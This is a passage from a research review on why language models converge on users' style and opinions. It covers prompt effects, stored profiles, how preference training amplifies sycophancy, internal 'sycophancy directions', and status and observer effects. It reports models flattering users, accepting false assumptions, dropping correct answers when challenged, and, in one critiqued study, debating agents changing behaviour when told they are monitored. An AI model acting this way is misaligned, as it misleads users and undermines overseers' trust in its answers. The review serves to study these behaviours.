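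| Measure | Accuracy first | No prompt | Supportive | Strongly agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmed the user | 50% | 78% | 94% | 94% |
| Accepted the user's assumptions | 20% | 50% | 59% | 72% |
| Cleared both sides of the same conflict | 19% | 25% | 41% | 63% |
| Gave the right answer after repeated challenges | 82% | 60% | 45% | 9% |

The third measure is the clearest case of convergence. The model read two accounts of one conflict, one from each side, and "cleared both sides" if it told each person they were not at fault. It did this more often with the supportive prompt. But that prompt also instructed the model to look for reasons the user might be right, so it called for some agreement as well as kindness. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they did not separate tone from agreement.

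They also had users state a view and then ask a question with two possible answers. A model that ignored the users' views would match them about half the time. With no prompt, GPT-5.4-mini matched them 72 to 80 percent of the time across questions about politics, philosophy and language research. The supportive and strongly agreeing versions matched users less often on politics than on the other two subjects. Results for factual or personal questions may therefore overstate how much a friendly manner changes political answers.

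Prompts that reduce sycophancy can make a model colder. *FIGS* (2026) scored sycophancy and empathy separately in eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. It reports that the models were often sycophantic but rarely cold by default. When told to prioritise accuracy, all eight became less sycophantic but more often withheld reassurance that the user deserved. In a smaller test of four models, an accuracy prompt that explicitly allowed warmth still made two of them withhold deserved reassurance more often.

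Users also associate sycophancy with kindness. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people who rated a chatbot as more sycophantic also tended to rate it as more agreeable (a correlation of 0.47) and more empathetic (0.32).

The warm rewrites in Ibrahim and colleagues' study combined sympathy with informal language, so the results can't show whether informality alone would increase agreement. Instructing a model to sound human might not have the same effect if its replies were casual but unsympathetic.

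### Chat histories and memory

A chatbot can learn about a user from earlier conversations or from a short stored profile. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* tested both with real chats. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini for their everyday questions, asking an average of 90 each. The researchers then gave five models each student's history, or a profile summarising it, followed by ten personal dilemmas adapted from Reddit. In every dilemma, Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong.

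The study distinguishes agreement sycophancy (being too affirming or flattering) from perspective sycophancy (reflecting the user's viewpoint too closely). For the dilemmas, a reply counted as agreement sycophancy if it gave no hint that the user had done something wrong.

| Model | Sycophantic with no context | Change with chat history (points) | Change with profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
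| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

A profile contains less information than the history behind it, yet it had a much larger effect on Claude, Gemini and GPT-4.1 Mini. The researchers suspect this was partly because the profile came with a prompt telling the model to personalise its answer. Summarising may also contribute. Across three memory systems and five models, *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found more sycophancy with stored memories than with full chat histories, and traced much of the increase to the step that extracts memories from a conversation. The user in those conversations had expressed a misconception. A summary may keep the misconception and drop the assistant's correction, though a better summary could avoid this.

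Some of the increase with chat histories may have nothing to do with the user. When the researchers replaced the students' histories with unrelated conversations of the same length, agreement still rose by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama.

### Profiles that match the user

A profile might increase agreement because it describes this particular user, or because any personal description makes a model more accommodating. *From Preference Data to Personalization* tested these explanations by giving 14 models either the right person's profile or someone else's. The researchers created 3,298 messages for invented users from an existing public collection, and each message contained a claim designed to get a model to agree with that particular user. They measured how often models endorsed or failed to challenge claims that needed correction.

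Placing the right person's profile just before the message raised this rate by 7.0 points on average, while someone else's profile made little difference. The rate rose in all 14 models, by as little as 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and as much as 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

It isn't clear why the match matters. Because the researchers wrote each message to suit its user, the matching profile may make a doubtful claim look better supported. Suppose a user exaggerates what a herbal remedy can do. A profile describing her as a trained herbalist gives the model a poor reason to defer to her, while a profile of an accountant gives it none. Deferring to her for that reason would be misplaced trust in her expertise more than an attempt to please her.

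Personal conversations without a profile had a smaller effect. About 32,000 tokens of a user's earlier chats raised inappropriate agreement by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when the chats came from a different person. An equally long conversation about mathematics, science and coding lowered it by 1.5 points. Unrelated conversations had increased agreement in the study of students' chats, so the effect of irrelevant text seems to vary with the text and the model.

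The matching profile also had less effect when the long technical conversation came between it and the message, with a total increase of only 2.4 points. A chatbot that inserts a stored profile right before each question may therefore be more sycophantic than one that inserts it at the start of a long chat.

### Advice and debate

Personal information can make a model challenge a user more. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models descriptions of invented users, including their age, education and personality. Another model compared each personalised reply with a generic one. If personal information made no difference, the personalised reply would win 50 percent of comparisons.

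On questions about personal problems, the personalised reply was more emotionally validating in 66 percent of comparisons and more hedged in 70 percent, but more accepting of the user's framing of the problem in only 27 percent. When users described conflicts in which they were at fault, personalised replies were again more validating, but no more or less likely to hold the user responsible.

The models were more accommodating in debates when they had a profile of the user. Each debate began with GPT-4o's argument for a position, such as that biofuel is a sustainable way to cut carbon emissions. The user then said they strongly disagreed, without giving a reason, and the nine models replied. The personalised reply was more open to the user's view in 73 percent of comparisons. The researchers also tested one model with neutral text in place of the profile and found no such effect.

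Kelley and Riedl think that the model's role explains the difference. An adviser can use personal information to diagnose a problem, while a debate partner may treat it as a reason to get along. This is plausible, but the role was not the only thing that changed. The researchers measured acceptance of the user's framing when the model gave advice, and openness to the user's opinion when it debated. Advice that mentions a user's personality may also look like a new framing of the problem simply because the original question left personality out. A better test would compare advice and debate on the same subject, using the same measure.

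A model can also use more open language without changing its position. In a further test with Qwen3 235B, one copy of the model defended a position against another for ten rounds. Giving the defender a profile of its opponent did not significantly increase how often it switched sides. The defender did switch more often when the opponent also argued from invented personal experience, but in that case the opponent's arguments were different as well as more personal.

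### Political views in ordinary chats

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* also used the students' chats to study political stance. It had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini suggest a government policy on each of ten subjects, including abortion, immigration and taxes. Each student saw one answer generated with their chat history and one without it, and rated on a four-point scale how close each was to their own views.

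On average, the history did not bring the answers significantly closer to the students' views, although the students rated the two answers differently about half the time. A history could therefore change an answer without bringing it closer to the user's views.

The models seemed to move toward the views of students whose politics they had inferred correctly. The researchers had each model describe a student's political views from the chats, and the student rated the description's accuracy. When students rated the description very accurate, Claude's answers were about 0.4 points closer to their views than when it declined to guess, and GPT-4.1 Mini's were 0.24 points closer.

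The same pattern could appear if some students rate more generously than others. A student who rates the model's description of them as very accurate may also rate its policy suggestions as very close to their views. The analysis adjusts for the students' gender and politics, but not for how generously they rate.

The models also often had little information about the students' politics. They declined to describe a student's politics far more often than a student's personality, probably because most chats were about things like coursework, code and travel.

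## Which stage of training produces which kind of convergence

Prompts and profiles can only draw on tendencies that a model acquired in training. The evidence is mostly consistent with the idea that learning to predict text teaches a model to continue in the user's register, though that evidence comes from comparing finished models. Preference training only partly explains why models agree with the user's stance. Base models already lean toward a user's stated opinion, and preference training has made some models more sycophantic and others less.

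### How text prediction carries a style forward

During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the training program then adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the word that came next. Style helps with these predictions because a document that starts casually will probably stay casual.

Suppose that half of all documents are casual and half are formal, and that contractions such as "don't" appear in 80 percent of casual sentences and 20 percent of formal ones. With no other information, a good predictor gives the next sentence a 50 percent chance of containing a contraction. If the first sentence contains one, the document is casual with a probability of 0.80, so the chance for the second sentence becomes

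0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.68

If the first sentence has no contraction, the chance falls to 0.32. The predictor would therefore get a coordination score of 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 without taking any listener into account.

Blevins and colleagues suggest that models converge because they learn from complete documents, often by a single author. In a chat, the user's message is part of the text that the model continues. This could also explain over-convergence. Two paragraphs by one author usually resemble each other more than two people's turns in a conversation do, so a model that continues a chat as it would an article or book would copy too much of the user's style. Blevins and colleagues did not test this idea. One test would be to train one model on dialogues and another on single-author prose, then compare how much they converge.

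The evidence is better that models repeat what they have just read. Blevins and colleagues cite experiments by Sinclair, Jumelet and others in which a grammatical construction in the preceding text affected the model's next sentence, as it does in people. They also cite work by Gonen and colleagues on irrelevant details that leak into a model's output. For example, a model told that a character likes yellow may write that the character drives a school bus.

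In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) on multiple-choice questions to separate repetition from persuasion. They sometimes added a sentence such as "One of the listed options is B." This gives no reason to choose B, but it made B more likely in every checkpoint, including the base models. On one set of questions, it had between half and all of the effect of telling the model that a professor had answered B. Copying can therefore affect what a model answers as well as how it writes.

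Some parts of language models, called induction heads, do a simple kind of copying. They find an earlier occurrence of the current word and make the word that followed it more likely to come next. If a user has written "the Kiev regime", an induction head would make "regime" more likely the next time the model writes "Kiev". This could explain repeated phrases, but matching how often someone uses pronouns probably requires more than copying.

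### Base models and the versions trained from them

If text prediction causes convergence in register, base models should converge more than the chat models trained from them. Blevins and colleagues tested both versions of each Llama and Gemma model, and the base versions converged more on most measures. The difference was clearest for Gemma. Kou and colleagues mostly found the same pattern when they tested requests in different styles.

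The instruction-tuned models were often closer to the human level of convergence, because the base models had converged too much. On function words in the everyday dialogues, instruction-tuned Llama models mostly matched the human level, while instruction-tuned Gemma models converged less than people did on articles, conjunctions and impersonal pronouns. The Gemma models' fixed habits of word use explain some of this shortfall. The largest instruction-tuned Gemma model used more conjunctions than the human speaker in 47 percent of replies and more than its base model in 59 percent.

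Proper nouns were the exception, since base models repeated them about as often as people did, while instruction-tuned models repeated them significantly more. Blevins and colleagues think the difference comes from the training objectives. Instruction tuning may teach a model to address exactly what the user asked about, which often means naming it, and to use the same polished prose for everyone.

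These comparisons use released models, so they can't isolate the effect of instruction tuning. The chat versions of Llama and Gemma also went through preference training, and either stage could have reduced the convergence.

Model size made little difference. Larger models converged slightly less on message length, function words and proper nouns, which brought them closer to human behavior, but the trend was not statistically significant. Vijjini and colleagues also found no consistent effect of size on coordination between speakers of different rank. From the smaller to the larger model in each family, the higher-ranking speaker's score fell from 6.7 to 6.4 for Llama and from 7.0 to 6.7 for Qwen, but rose from 5.7 to 6.4 for Mistral.

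Vijjini and colleagues compared models before and after preference training. For Mistral 7B, the lower-ranking speaker's coordination score fell from 6.4 to 6.1, and the higher-ranking speaker's rose from 5.4 to 5.7. They conclude that models acquire coordination before preference training. The results for OLMo 32B weaken that evidence, because the higher-ranking speaker's score fell from 6.1 to 4.8, although they report no significant differences between the stages. They also didn't test base models, so the coordination could come from pretraining or from instruction tuning, and their score doesn't measure whether two speakers become more alike.

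### How rewarding preferred answers can teach agreement

Sycophancy is usually attributed to preference training, an explanation that goes back to two papers. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) showed that chat models repeat users' stated views. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that people, and the reward models trained on their choices, often prefer a well-written answer that agrees with the user. The first paper supports the explanation less than its reputation suggests because, as Yao and colleagues point out, it found the same agreement in large base models, and preference training neither increased nor removed it.

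Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how raters' preferences could produce sycophancy. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of preference training.) Raters first choose between pairs of answers. A reward model then learns to give each answer a score r such that

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

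If raters prefer A 60 percent of the time, its score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. In the idealised case, training then changes the probability of each answer to

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × r)

where β measures how hard the training pushes toward high scores.

Suppose a model initially agrees with a user's false belief 30 percent of the time, and raters prefer agreement to correction in 60 percent of comparisons. Each unit of β multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.5. With β = 1, the model agrees 39 percent of the time, and with β = 5, 76 percent. A mild preference among raters can therefore produce a strong tendency in the model, but only if the model sometimes agreed to begin with.

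If raters like answers that agree with whoever is asking, the reward model can score a left-wing answer higher for one user and a right-wing answer higher for another, even if the raters don't favour either side of politics. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, since that person will often share the mistaken belief expressed in the question.

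The reward depends on the average of the log-odds, so raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons without training the model to agree more. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 60 percent of the time in nine out of ten pairings of answers, but only 1 percent of the time in the tenth, where the agreeing answer is terrible. They still prefer agreement in 54 percent of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are slightly negative, so light training would make the model agree less.

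Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on questions where the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 percent of questions. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the questions where agreement scored higher on average and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. The experiment used this selection as a stand-in for training a model on the reward.

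### What raters and automated judges prefer

*From Preference Data to Personalization* used three collections of human choices to measure how strongly raters prefer agreement. A language model scored each answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation.

| Collection | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Preferred answer less agreeable | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
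| HH-RLHF (Anthropic crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public site) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59 percent of the time in the first two collections and 52 percent in the third. The paper calls these gaps weak, but in the idealised calculation above, a preference of about that size was enough to cause a large change under strong training. Much of the preference, however, was for agreeing with users who were right. On valid factual claims, the gap was over 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. On invalid claims about morals and relationships, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The researchers did not train a model on any of these collections, so the audit does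 not show what a model would learn from them.

The researchers ran a training experiment with automated judges. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, another model wrote one set of grading rules that promoted the value and one that promoted its opposite. The rules for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views", although nobody had asked for rules about agreement. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B separately with each set. It agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time after training with the rules that promoted the values, 36.9 percent with the opposite rules, and 37.9 percent with a neutral judge. Rules that promoted a value led to more inappropriate agreement than their opposites for all 20 values, but the researchers had picked values likely to show the effect, and 20 randomly chosen values had mixed results.

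### Agreement before preference training

Earlier work reviewed by Yao and colleagues gives conflicting evidence about where sycophancy originates. Wei and colleagues (2023) found it in Google's larger PaLM base models and found that instruction tuning increased it. But the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist repeated one of Perez and colleagues' tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy.

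*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three models whose developers had released a version after each stage of training. In the test closest to political stance, users described their background and beliefs, then asked the model which of two positions it supported on a question about politics, philosophy or language research. The table shows how often the model chose the user's side. A model that ignored the user's views would do so about half the time.

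| Model | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

Two further tests measured whether the models gave up correct answers under pressure and whether they were too affirming when giving advice. Across the nine combinations of model and test, preference training increased sycophancy in four, by an average of 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues stress that the instruction-tuned versions already scored at least 92 percent as high as the preference-trained versions. This comparison somewhat understates the effect of preference training, because the scores include any sycophancy already present in the base model. In the opinion test, preference training accounted for 7.2 of the 21.4 points that Tülu gained between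 its base and final versions. OLMo's largest increase came after preference training, from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

Human preferences may also have influenced the models before preference training, during instruction tuning. Much of the data for that stage came from other companies' chat models, which had already been through preference training. A model that imitates their answers could learn their sycophancy without any preference training of its own.

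Yao and colleagues think researchers disagree partly because they measure different things. A model changes its answer only if the user's claim outweighs its confidence in its original answer. Suppose a base model considers the right answer three times as likely as the wrong one, and a chat model considers it 30 times as likely. If a user's claim multiplies the odds of the wrong answer over the right one by four in both models, the base model switches and the chat model doesn't, even though the claim influenced them equally.

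Using probabilities in this way, Yao and colleagues found that a claim placed before the question influenced every base model. How much influence a claim had depended on its source, and the order of sources was nearly the same in base models as in the released models trained from them. For example, a professor's claim had more influence than one from a stranger who is usually wrong. In 196 of 200 comparisons between two claims, the same claim was more influential in both the base and released versions.

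When the user instead objected after the model had answered, saying "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers. The released models dropped more than half of the answers they held least firmly, and between 6 and 52 percent of those they held most firmly. Tülu backed down most after instruction tuning and less after preference training, while OLMo 2 backed down more with each stage. So the tendency to follow hints in the prompt seems to come from pretraining, and the tendency to back down in conversation seems to come from later training. The test covered only multiple-choice questions with right answers, so the results may not apply to political disagreement.

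### Changing the preference data

Comparing models across training stages shows when a behaviour appears, but each stage changes both the data and the training method. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) also retrained models with different preference data in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They asked 1,000 factual questions that all their models initially answered correctly, then challenged the answers in 11 ways, such as "That's wrong! Try again." OLMo 3 gave way 12 percent of the time after instruction tuning and 32 percent after preference training.

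For each prompt in about half of OLMo 3's preference data, the developers used an answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as the preferred one and an answer from a tiny model, Qwen3-0.6B, as the rejected one. The large model usually writes better answers, but it also gave way to challenges 22.5 times as often. When Blank and colleagues trained OLMo 3 only on these pairs, it gave way 35 percent of the time. When they swapped the preferred and rejected answers, the rate fell to 0.6 percent.

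They then trained 15 versions on answers from different pairs of models. The ratio between the two models' rates of giving way explained 76 percent of the variation in how often the new model gave way. Tülu's original preference data had slightly reduced its sycophancy, but retraining it on answers from the two Qwen models more than doubled the rate.

The raters' preference for agreement described by Sharma and colleagues can't easily explain this result, because the preferred answers agreed with the user slightly less often than the rejected ones (5.9 versus 6.4 percent). When only one of the two answers accepted a user's false assumption, it was the preferred answer 10.6 percent of the time. The model seems to have learned from many small differences between the two models' writing. Training on the preferred answers alone produced less than half of the increase, so the contrast with the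 rejected ones mattered. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible did not help. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) similarly reports only a slight reduction after removing 30,000 pairs.

Yang and colleagues saw a much smaller change in OLMo 3 at the same stage, from 60.5 to 63.8 percent. Their users pressed harder, with arguments and citations, and the model already gave way most of the time before preference training. Both studies found a decrease in Tülu. Blank and colleagues' experiment shows that preference training can cause sycophancy in two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Whether it does so depends on the data. Neither Blank and colleagues' experiment nor the one with automated judges measured register, so the claim that pretraining causes stylistic convergence still has no comparable test.

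### Inside the model

Researchers can look for sycophancy in a model's internal activity much as Sun and colleagues looked for a conversational pattern. They average this activity over cases where the model gave in to a suggestion, subtract the average over cases where it resisted, and treat the difference as a direction associated with giving in. If adding or subtracting that direction changes the model's answer, the direction has a causal effect on its behaviour.

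Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, did this for five chat models and seven kinds of misleading cue, including a user's suggested answer and a fake earlier answer by the model itself. Subtracting the direction restored the correct answer in 7 to 20 percent of cases where a cue had misled the model, compared with under 5 percent for a random direction. Where the correct answer was restored, the model still had the information it needed. The directions for different cues did not reduce to a single tendency to agree, and in Llama, those for the user's suggestion and the fake earlier answer pointed in partly opposite ways.

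Gupta and colleagues also conclude that later training creates most of this weakness, because four of the five base models gave in less than 4 percent as often as their chat versions. But these are counts of lost correct answers, so a base model that answered fewer questions correctly at first would also have fewer to lose. The fifth base model, Qwen 2.5, gave in more often than its chat version, possibly because its developers had included text written by earlier chat models in its pretraining data. Yao and colleagues found that base models also changed their answers more often than chat versions when the suggestion came in a single message, because the base models' initial answers were less firm.

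A model's internal representation of the right answer might also weaken as it processes a wrong claim. Yao and colleagues cite work by Joswin and colleagues (2026) in which the correct answer became harder to read from a model's hidden layers as the source of a wrong claim became more authoritative. That would be closer to persuasion than to concealing an answer the model still represents.

For opinions, Yang and colleagues extracted a direction from questions that followed a description of the user's beliefs. Strengthening it raised a judge's sycophancy score for replies to users with mistaken beliefs from 23 to 50 out of 100 in SmolLM3 and from 22 to 42 in Tülu, but only from 27 to 28 in OLMo 3. For every model, the four training datasets that activated this direction most strongly came from instruction tuning, and datasets involving personas tended to activate it more than others. But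 the texts that activated it strongly also contained many words like "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly represent a cheerful tone.

Models can represent sycophancy long before developers turn them into assistants. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) had early versions of OLMo 3 continue stories about a character who agrees with everyone, and extracted a direction for sycophancy from the model's activations. A direction from within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining could still make the finished chat model more sycophantic. This shows that an early model can portray a sycophant, but it is little evidence of how often the model agrees with users by default. The direction had less effect after preference training, whereas Blank and colleagues found that OLMo 3 gave way more often at that stage. Playing a sycophant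 and abandoning a correct answer under pressure may therefore depend on partly separate mechanisms.

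## Whether models follow the social patterns of human accommodation

People converge more on some partners than on others, and their partners often converge on them in return. Sometimes they refuse to converge, as the Welsh learners did with their English interviewer. A model that only continued the text in front of it would match a judge's style as readily as a trainee's. Researchers have looked for several of the human patterns in language models, often by having models play people. The comparison is difficult partly because researchers dispute some of these patterns.

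### Status

The best-known evidence on status and style in human conversation comes from Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Echoes of Power*. They calculated coordination scores for 240,436 exchanges between Wikipedia editors and 50,389 exchanges between lawyers and Justices at the US Supreme Court, expecting people with less power to coordinate more. This held in court, where lawyers coordinated more with Justices than Justices did with lawyers, and more with the Chief Justice than with the other Justices.

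A person can also have power over someone who needs something from them. A lawyer most needs to persuade the Justices who lean toward the other side, and lawyers coordinated more with Justices who later voted against them than with those who voted for them. The unsympathetic Justices coordinated less with the lawyers than the sympathetic ones did. The lawyers' behavior shows that people can converge on someone's style without sharing their stance.

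On Wikipedia, editors coordinated more with administrators, as expected, but administrators also coordinated more with others than ordinary editors did. This seems to reflect who becomes an administrator, because future administrators already coordinated more before their election. After winning, they coordinated less, and other editors coordinated more with them. Candidates who lost coordinated more afterward.

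These changes within the same people are harder to dismiss than the differences between groups. Xu and colleagues found no extra convergence toward powerful speakers after accounting for message length, but they compared administrators with other editors and did not follow anyone through an election. A permanent difference in how much administrators write can't explain why one person's coordination changed, although winning an election might also change how much an editor writes in each message.

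Vijjini and colleagues looked for a status gap in models. They chose 14 pairs of unequal roles, such as bishop and priest or head chef and sous chef, and simulated 1,270 conversations with six models. In every model, the lower-ranking speaker coordinated slightly more, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in Llama 3.1 70B, where the lower-ranking speaker coordinated on an average of 7.1 of the eight word categories and the higher-ranking speaker on 6.4.

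This is weak evidence that models lack the human pattern. The courtroom study measured whether a word in one message affected the next reply, while Vijjini and colleagues compared word use over whole conversations, with a measure that doesn't rise when two speakers become more alike. And if Xu and colleagues are right about message length, status may have little or no effect on how much people accommodate, so models would have little or no such pattern to reproduce.

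Models express rank more clearly in other ways. In experiments with small groups of people, Kacewicz and colleagues found that leaders said "we" more and "I" less than other members did. Four of the six models showed the same pattern when Vijjini and colleagues gave them a task to discuss. "I", "me" and similar words made up 1.7 percent of GPT-4.1's words when it played the higher-ranking character and 2.3 percent when it played the lower-ranking one. For "we" and similar words, the figures were 3.7 and 2.9 percent. In arguments, all six models also persuaded their partners more often when playing the higher-ranking character, by 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points.

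However, both speakers in these conversations were characters. A model playing a teacher may defer to a principal because teachers in its training text do, which doesn't show that a chatbot would defer to a user who says she is a principal. A more direct test would give an ordinary assistant identically worded requests from users who state different jobs. Any difference in the style of the replies would then come from the user's status rather than the wording or length of the message.

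### Class and culture

In *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*, Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models adjust their style to social class. They collected text from Reddit and YouTube, sorted it by the socioeconomic status of the communities it came from, and had four models complete unfinished passages. They then compared the completions with the originals on 94 measures of grammar, vocabulary and rhetoric. The models changed their style only slightly between classes, and often roughly approximated or caricatured the original style. They were better at imitating the style of higher-status groups.

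A model could imitate higher-status writers better without responding to them more strongly, so better imitation alone doesn't show that it converges upward, as people do when they shift toward a more prestigious way of speaking. Suppose informality runs from 0 to 10, and a model normally writes at 3 and moves a fifth of the way toward whatever text it continues. With higher-status writers at 4, it reaches 3.2 and misses by 0.8. With lower-status writers at 8, it reaches 4 and misses by 4. The model is equally responsive to both groups, but it imitates the higher-status writers better because its usual style is much closer to theirs.

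The task also differs from conversation, because a model that completes a Reddit post is writing as a member of the community instead of replying to one. Someone who can't imitate a group's slang may still know how to talk to its members. But the small shifts fit the earlier finding that deployed chatbots answer informal English and African American English in nearly the same standard prose. Those chatbots were replying to users, so it is less likely that the completion task alone explains the lack of adjustment.

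The evidence on national culture is weaker. Chang and Wang (2025), in *Communication Accommodation Between Large Language Models and Users Across Cultures*, grouped users by published scores for their countries' cultures. Using Granger tests, they counted a model as adapting to a user if the user's earlier style helped to predict the model's later style, and vice versa. Models adapted to users more often than the reverse. Models adapted in 72 percent of cases with users from the most individualist countries and 64 percent with users from the least individualist ones. Users from the least hierarchical countries adapted to models in 31 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent for users from the most hierarchical ones.

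But the collection contains 27,172 exchanges in 8,011 conversations, or about 3.4 exchanges per conversation, so there is very little earlier style to base a prediction on. A country's average score also describes individuals poorly, and people in different countries may bring different topics to a chatbot. The differences between cultures are small enough that any of these problems could explain them.

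### Observers

Bell's account predicts that speakers adjust to people who are only listening, though less than to the people they address. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, applied his scheme to agents running on GPT-5.2. In each of 100 sessions, four agents debated for ten rounds whether AI is conscious. The system prompt gave one of five descriptions of who was watching.

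The researchers measured the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words. The table shows how much this ratio rose between the first and last rounds, along with the average message length.

| What the prompt said about observers | Rise in type-token ratio | Message length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers are monitoring and evaluating | 24.9% | 1,205 |
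| Monitoring and evaluation, with no institution named | 24.2% | 1,208 |
| An AI system is monitoring and evaluating, with no humans present | 22.2% | 1,201 |
| Nobody is monitoring | 20.6% | 1,198 |
| University researchers are the intended audience but are not monitoring | 17.7% | 1,239 |

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo conclude that the agents respond to being observed, and respond more to human observers than to an AI observer. The vocabulary results don't establish either claim. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the first and last rows differed significantly. The agents that thought researchers were monitoring them did not differ significantly from those that thought nobody was, or from those with an AI observer.

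The evidence on length is statistically stronger, since agents with an intended audience wrote significantly longer messages than all the others, though only by about 3 percent. Length can also lower the type-token ratio, because words like "the" repeat more often in a longer text, so a rise in the ratio could partly reflect shorter messages in later rounds.

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo report two independent runs of four conditions, with 20 debates per condition in each run. Individual debates varied enough that the two runs' averages for a condition should usually differ by one or two points. But in three of the four conditions, the reported averages are identical to one decimal place. This raises some doubt about whether the runs were independent, which makes the replication less reassuring.

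It is also unclear how the conditions correspond to Bell's roles. In all five, each agent addresses the other three. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo treat researchers who evaluate the debate as addressees and an audience that doesn't evaluate it as auditors. But an "intended audience" sounds more like an addressee than a monitor does. If the audience is closer to an addressee, the vocabulary results are in the reverse of the order Bell predicts, while the length results match the prediction.

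Most importantly, Bell's newscasters shifted toward a pronunciation that suited a particular audience, whereas a richer vocabulary is not convergence toward anyone. Researchers could test for a similar shift by telling a chatbot that a user's young child, or a colleague in the same specialty, will also read its answer, then checking whether its prose moves toward what that reader needs. Comparing these answers with replies addressed directly to the child or colleague would show whether the effect is weaker when the reader is not the person addressed, as it was for Sailor in Hawaii.

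### Agreement and liking

People also seem to converge more on partners they feel close to, although the evidence is less consistent than accommodation theory would suggest. In *Socially-mediated syntactic alignment*, Weatherholtz, Campbell-Kibler and Jaeger (2014) had participants listen to a political diatribe by one of three speakers with different accents. Some heard sentences like "Congress is giving too much money to welfare moochers", while others heard "Congress is giving welfare moochers too much money". The participants then described cartoons, such as a waitress giving a banana to a monk. If the speaker had put the recipient last, the researchers expected participants to favor descriptions like "giving a banana to the monk" over "giving the monk a banana".

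Participants tended to use the speaker's sentence structure, but how much they did so depended on how similar to the speaker they felt, how standard they thought the accent was, and whether they preferred to settle conflicts by compromise. The University of Rochester, where Jaeger worked, announced that participants who disagreed with the speaker's opinions aligned less or not at all. The paper's abstract, however, reports an overall alignment effect that did not depend on social perceptions, and it lists perceived similarity among the influences but not political agreement. The experiment is therefore better evidence that perceived similarity affects alignment than that political disagreement reduces it.

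Liking may not have a consistent effect either. *How social opinion influences syntactic processing* describes two experiments by Balcetis and Dale in which participants talked with an actor who was either nice or mean. In the first, participants copied the nice actor more on three of four sentence structures. In the second, the actor was either patient or rude with the experimenter, and participants copied the rude actor more. So if a model did not copy pleasant users more, its behaviour would not clearly differ from that of humans.

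The political experiments on models can't fill this gap, because they varied the user's politics and measured the model's stance. Weatherholtz and colleagues varied how a political message was phrased and measured the grammar of an unrelated description. Researchers could adapt their design by giving a model a political persona, having the user deliver a diatribe from the same or the opposing side, and then asking the model to describe the waitress. A model that simply copied would use the user's sentence structure equally often in both cases. If it copied allies more than opponents, its alignment would be selective, somewhat as human alignment is.

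### Whether convergence is mutual

Users in the ChatGPT logs converged toward the model about as much as people converge toward each other, so Blevins concludes that people accommodate modern chatbots as they would another person. Bhatt and Rios (2021) had earlier found a difference, which they attributed to the bots' incoherent replies, which disrupted the conversation. Blevins suggests that the unconscious processes behind human alignment operate as usual once a machine writes fluently enough.

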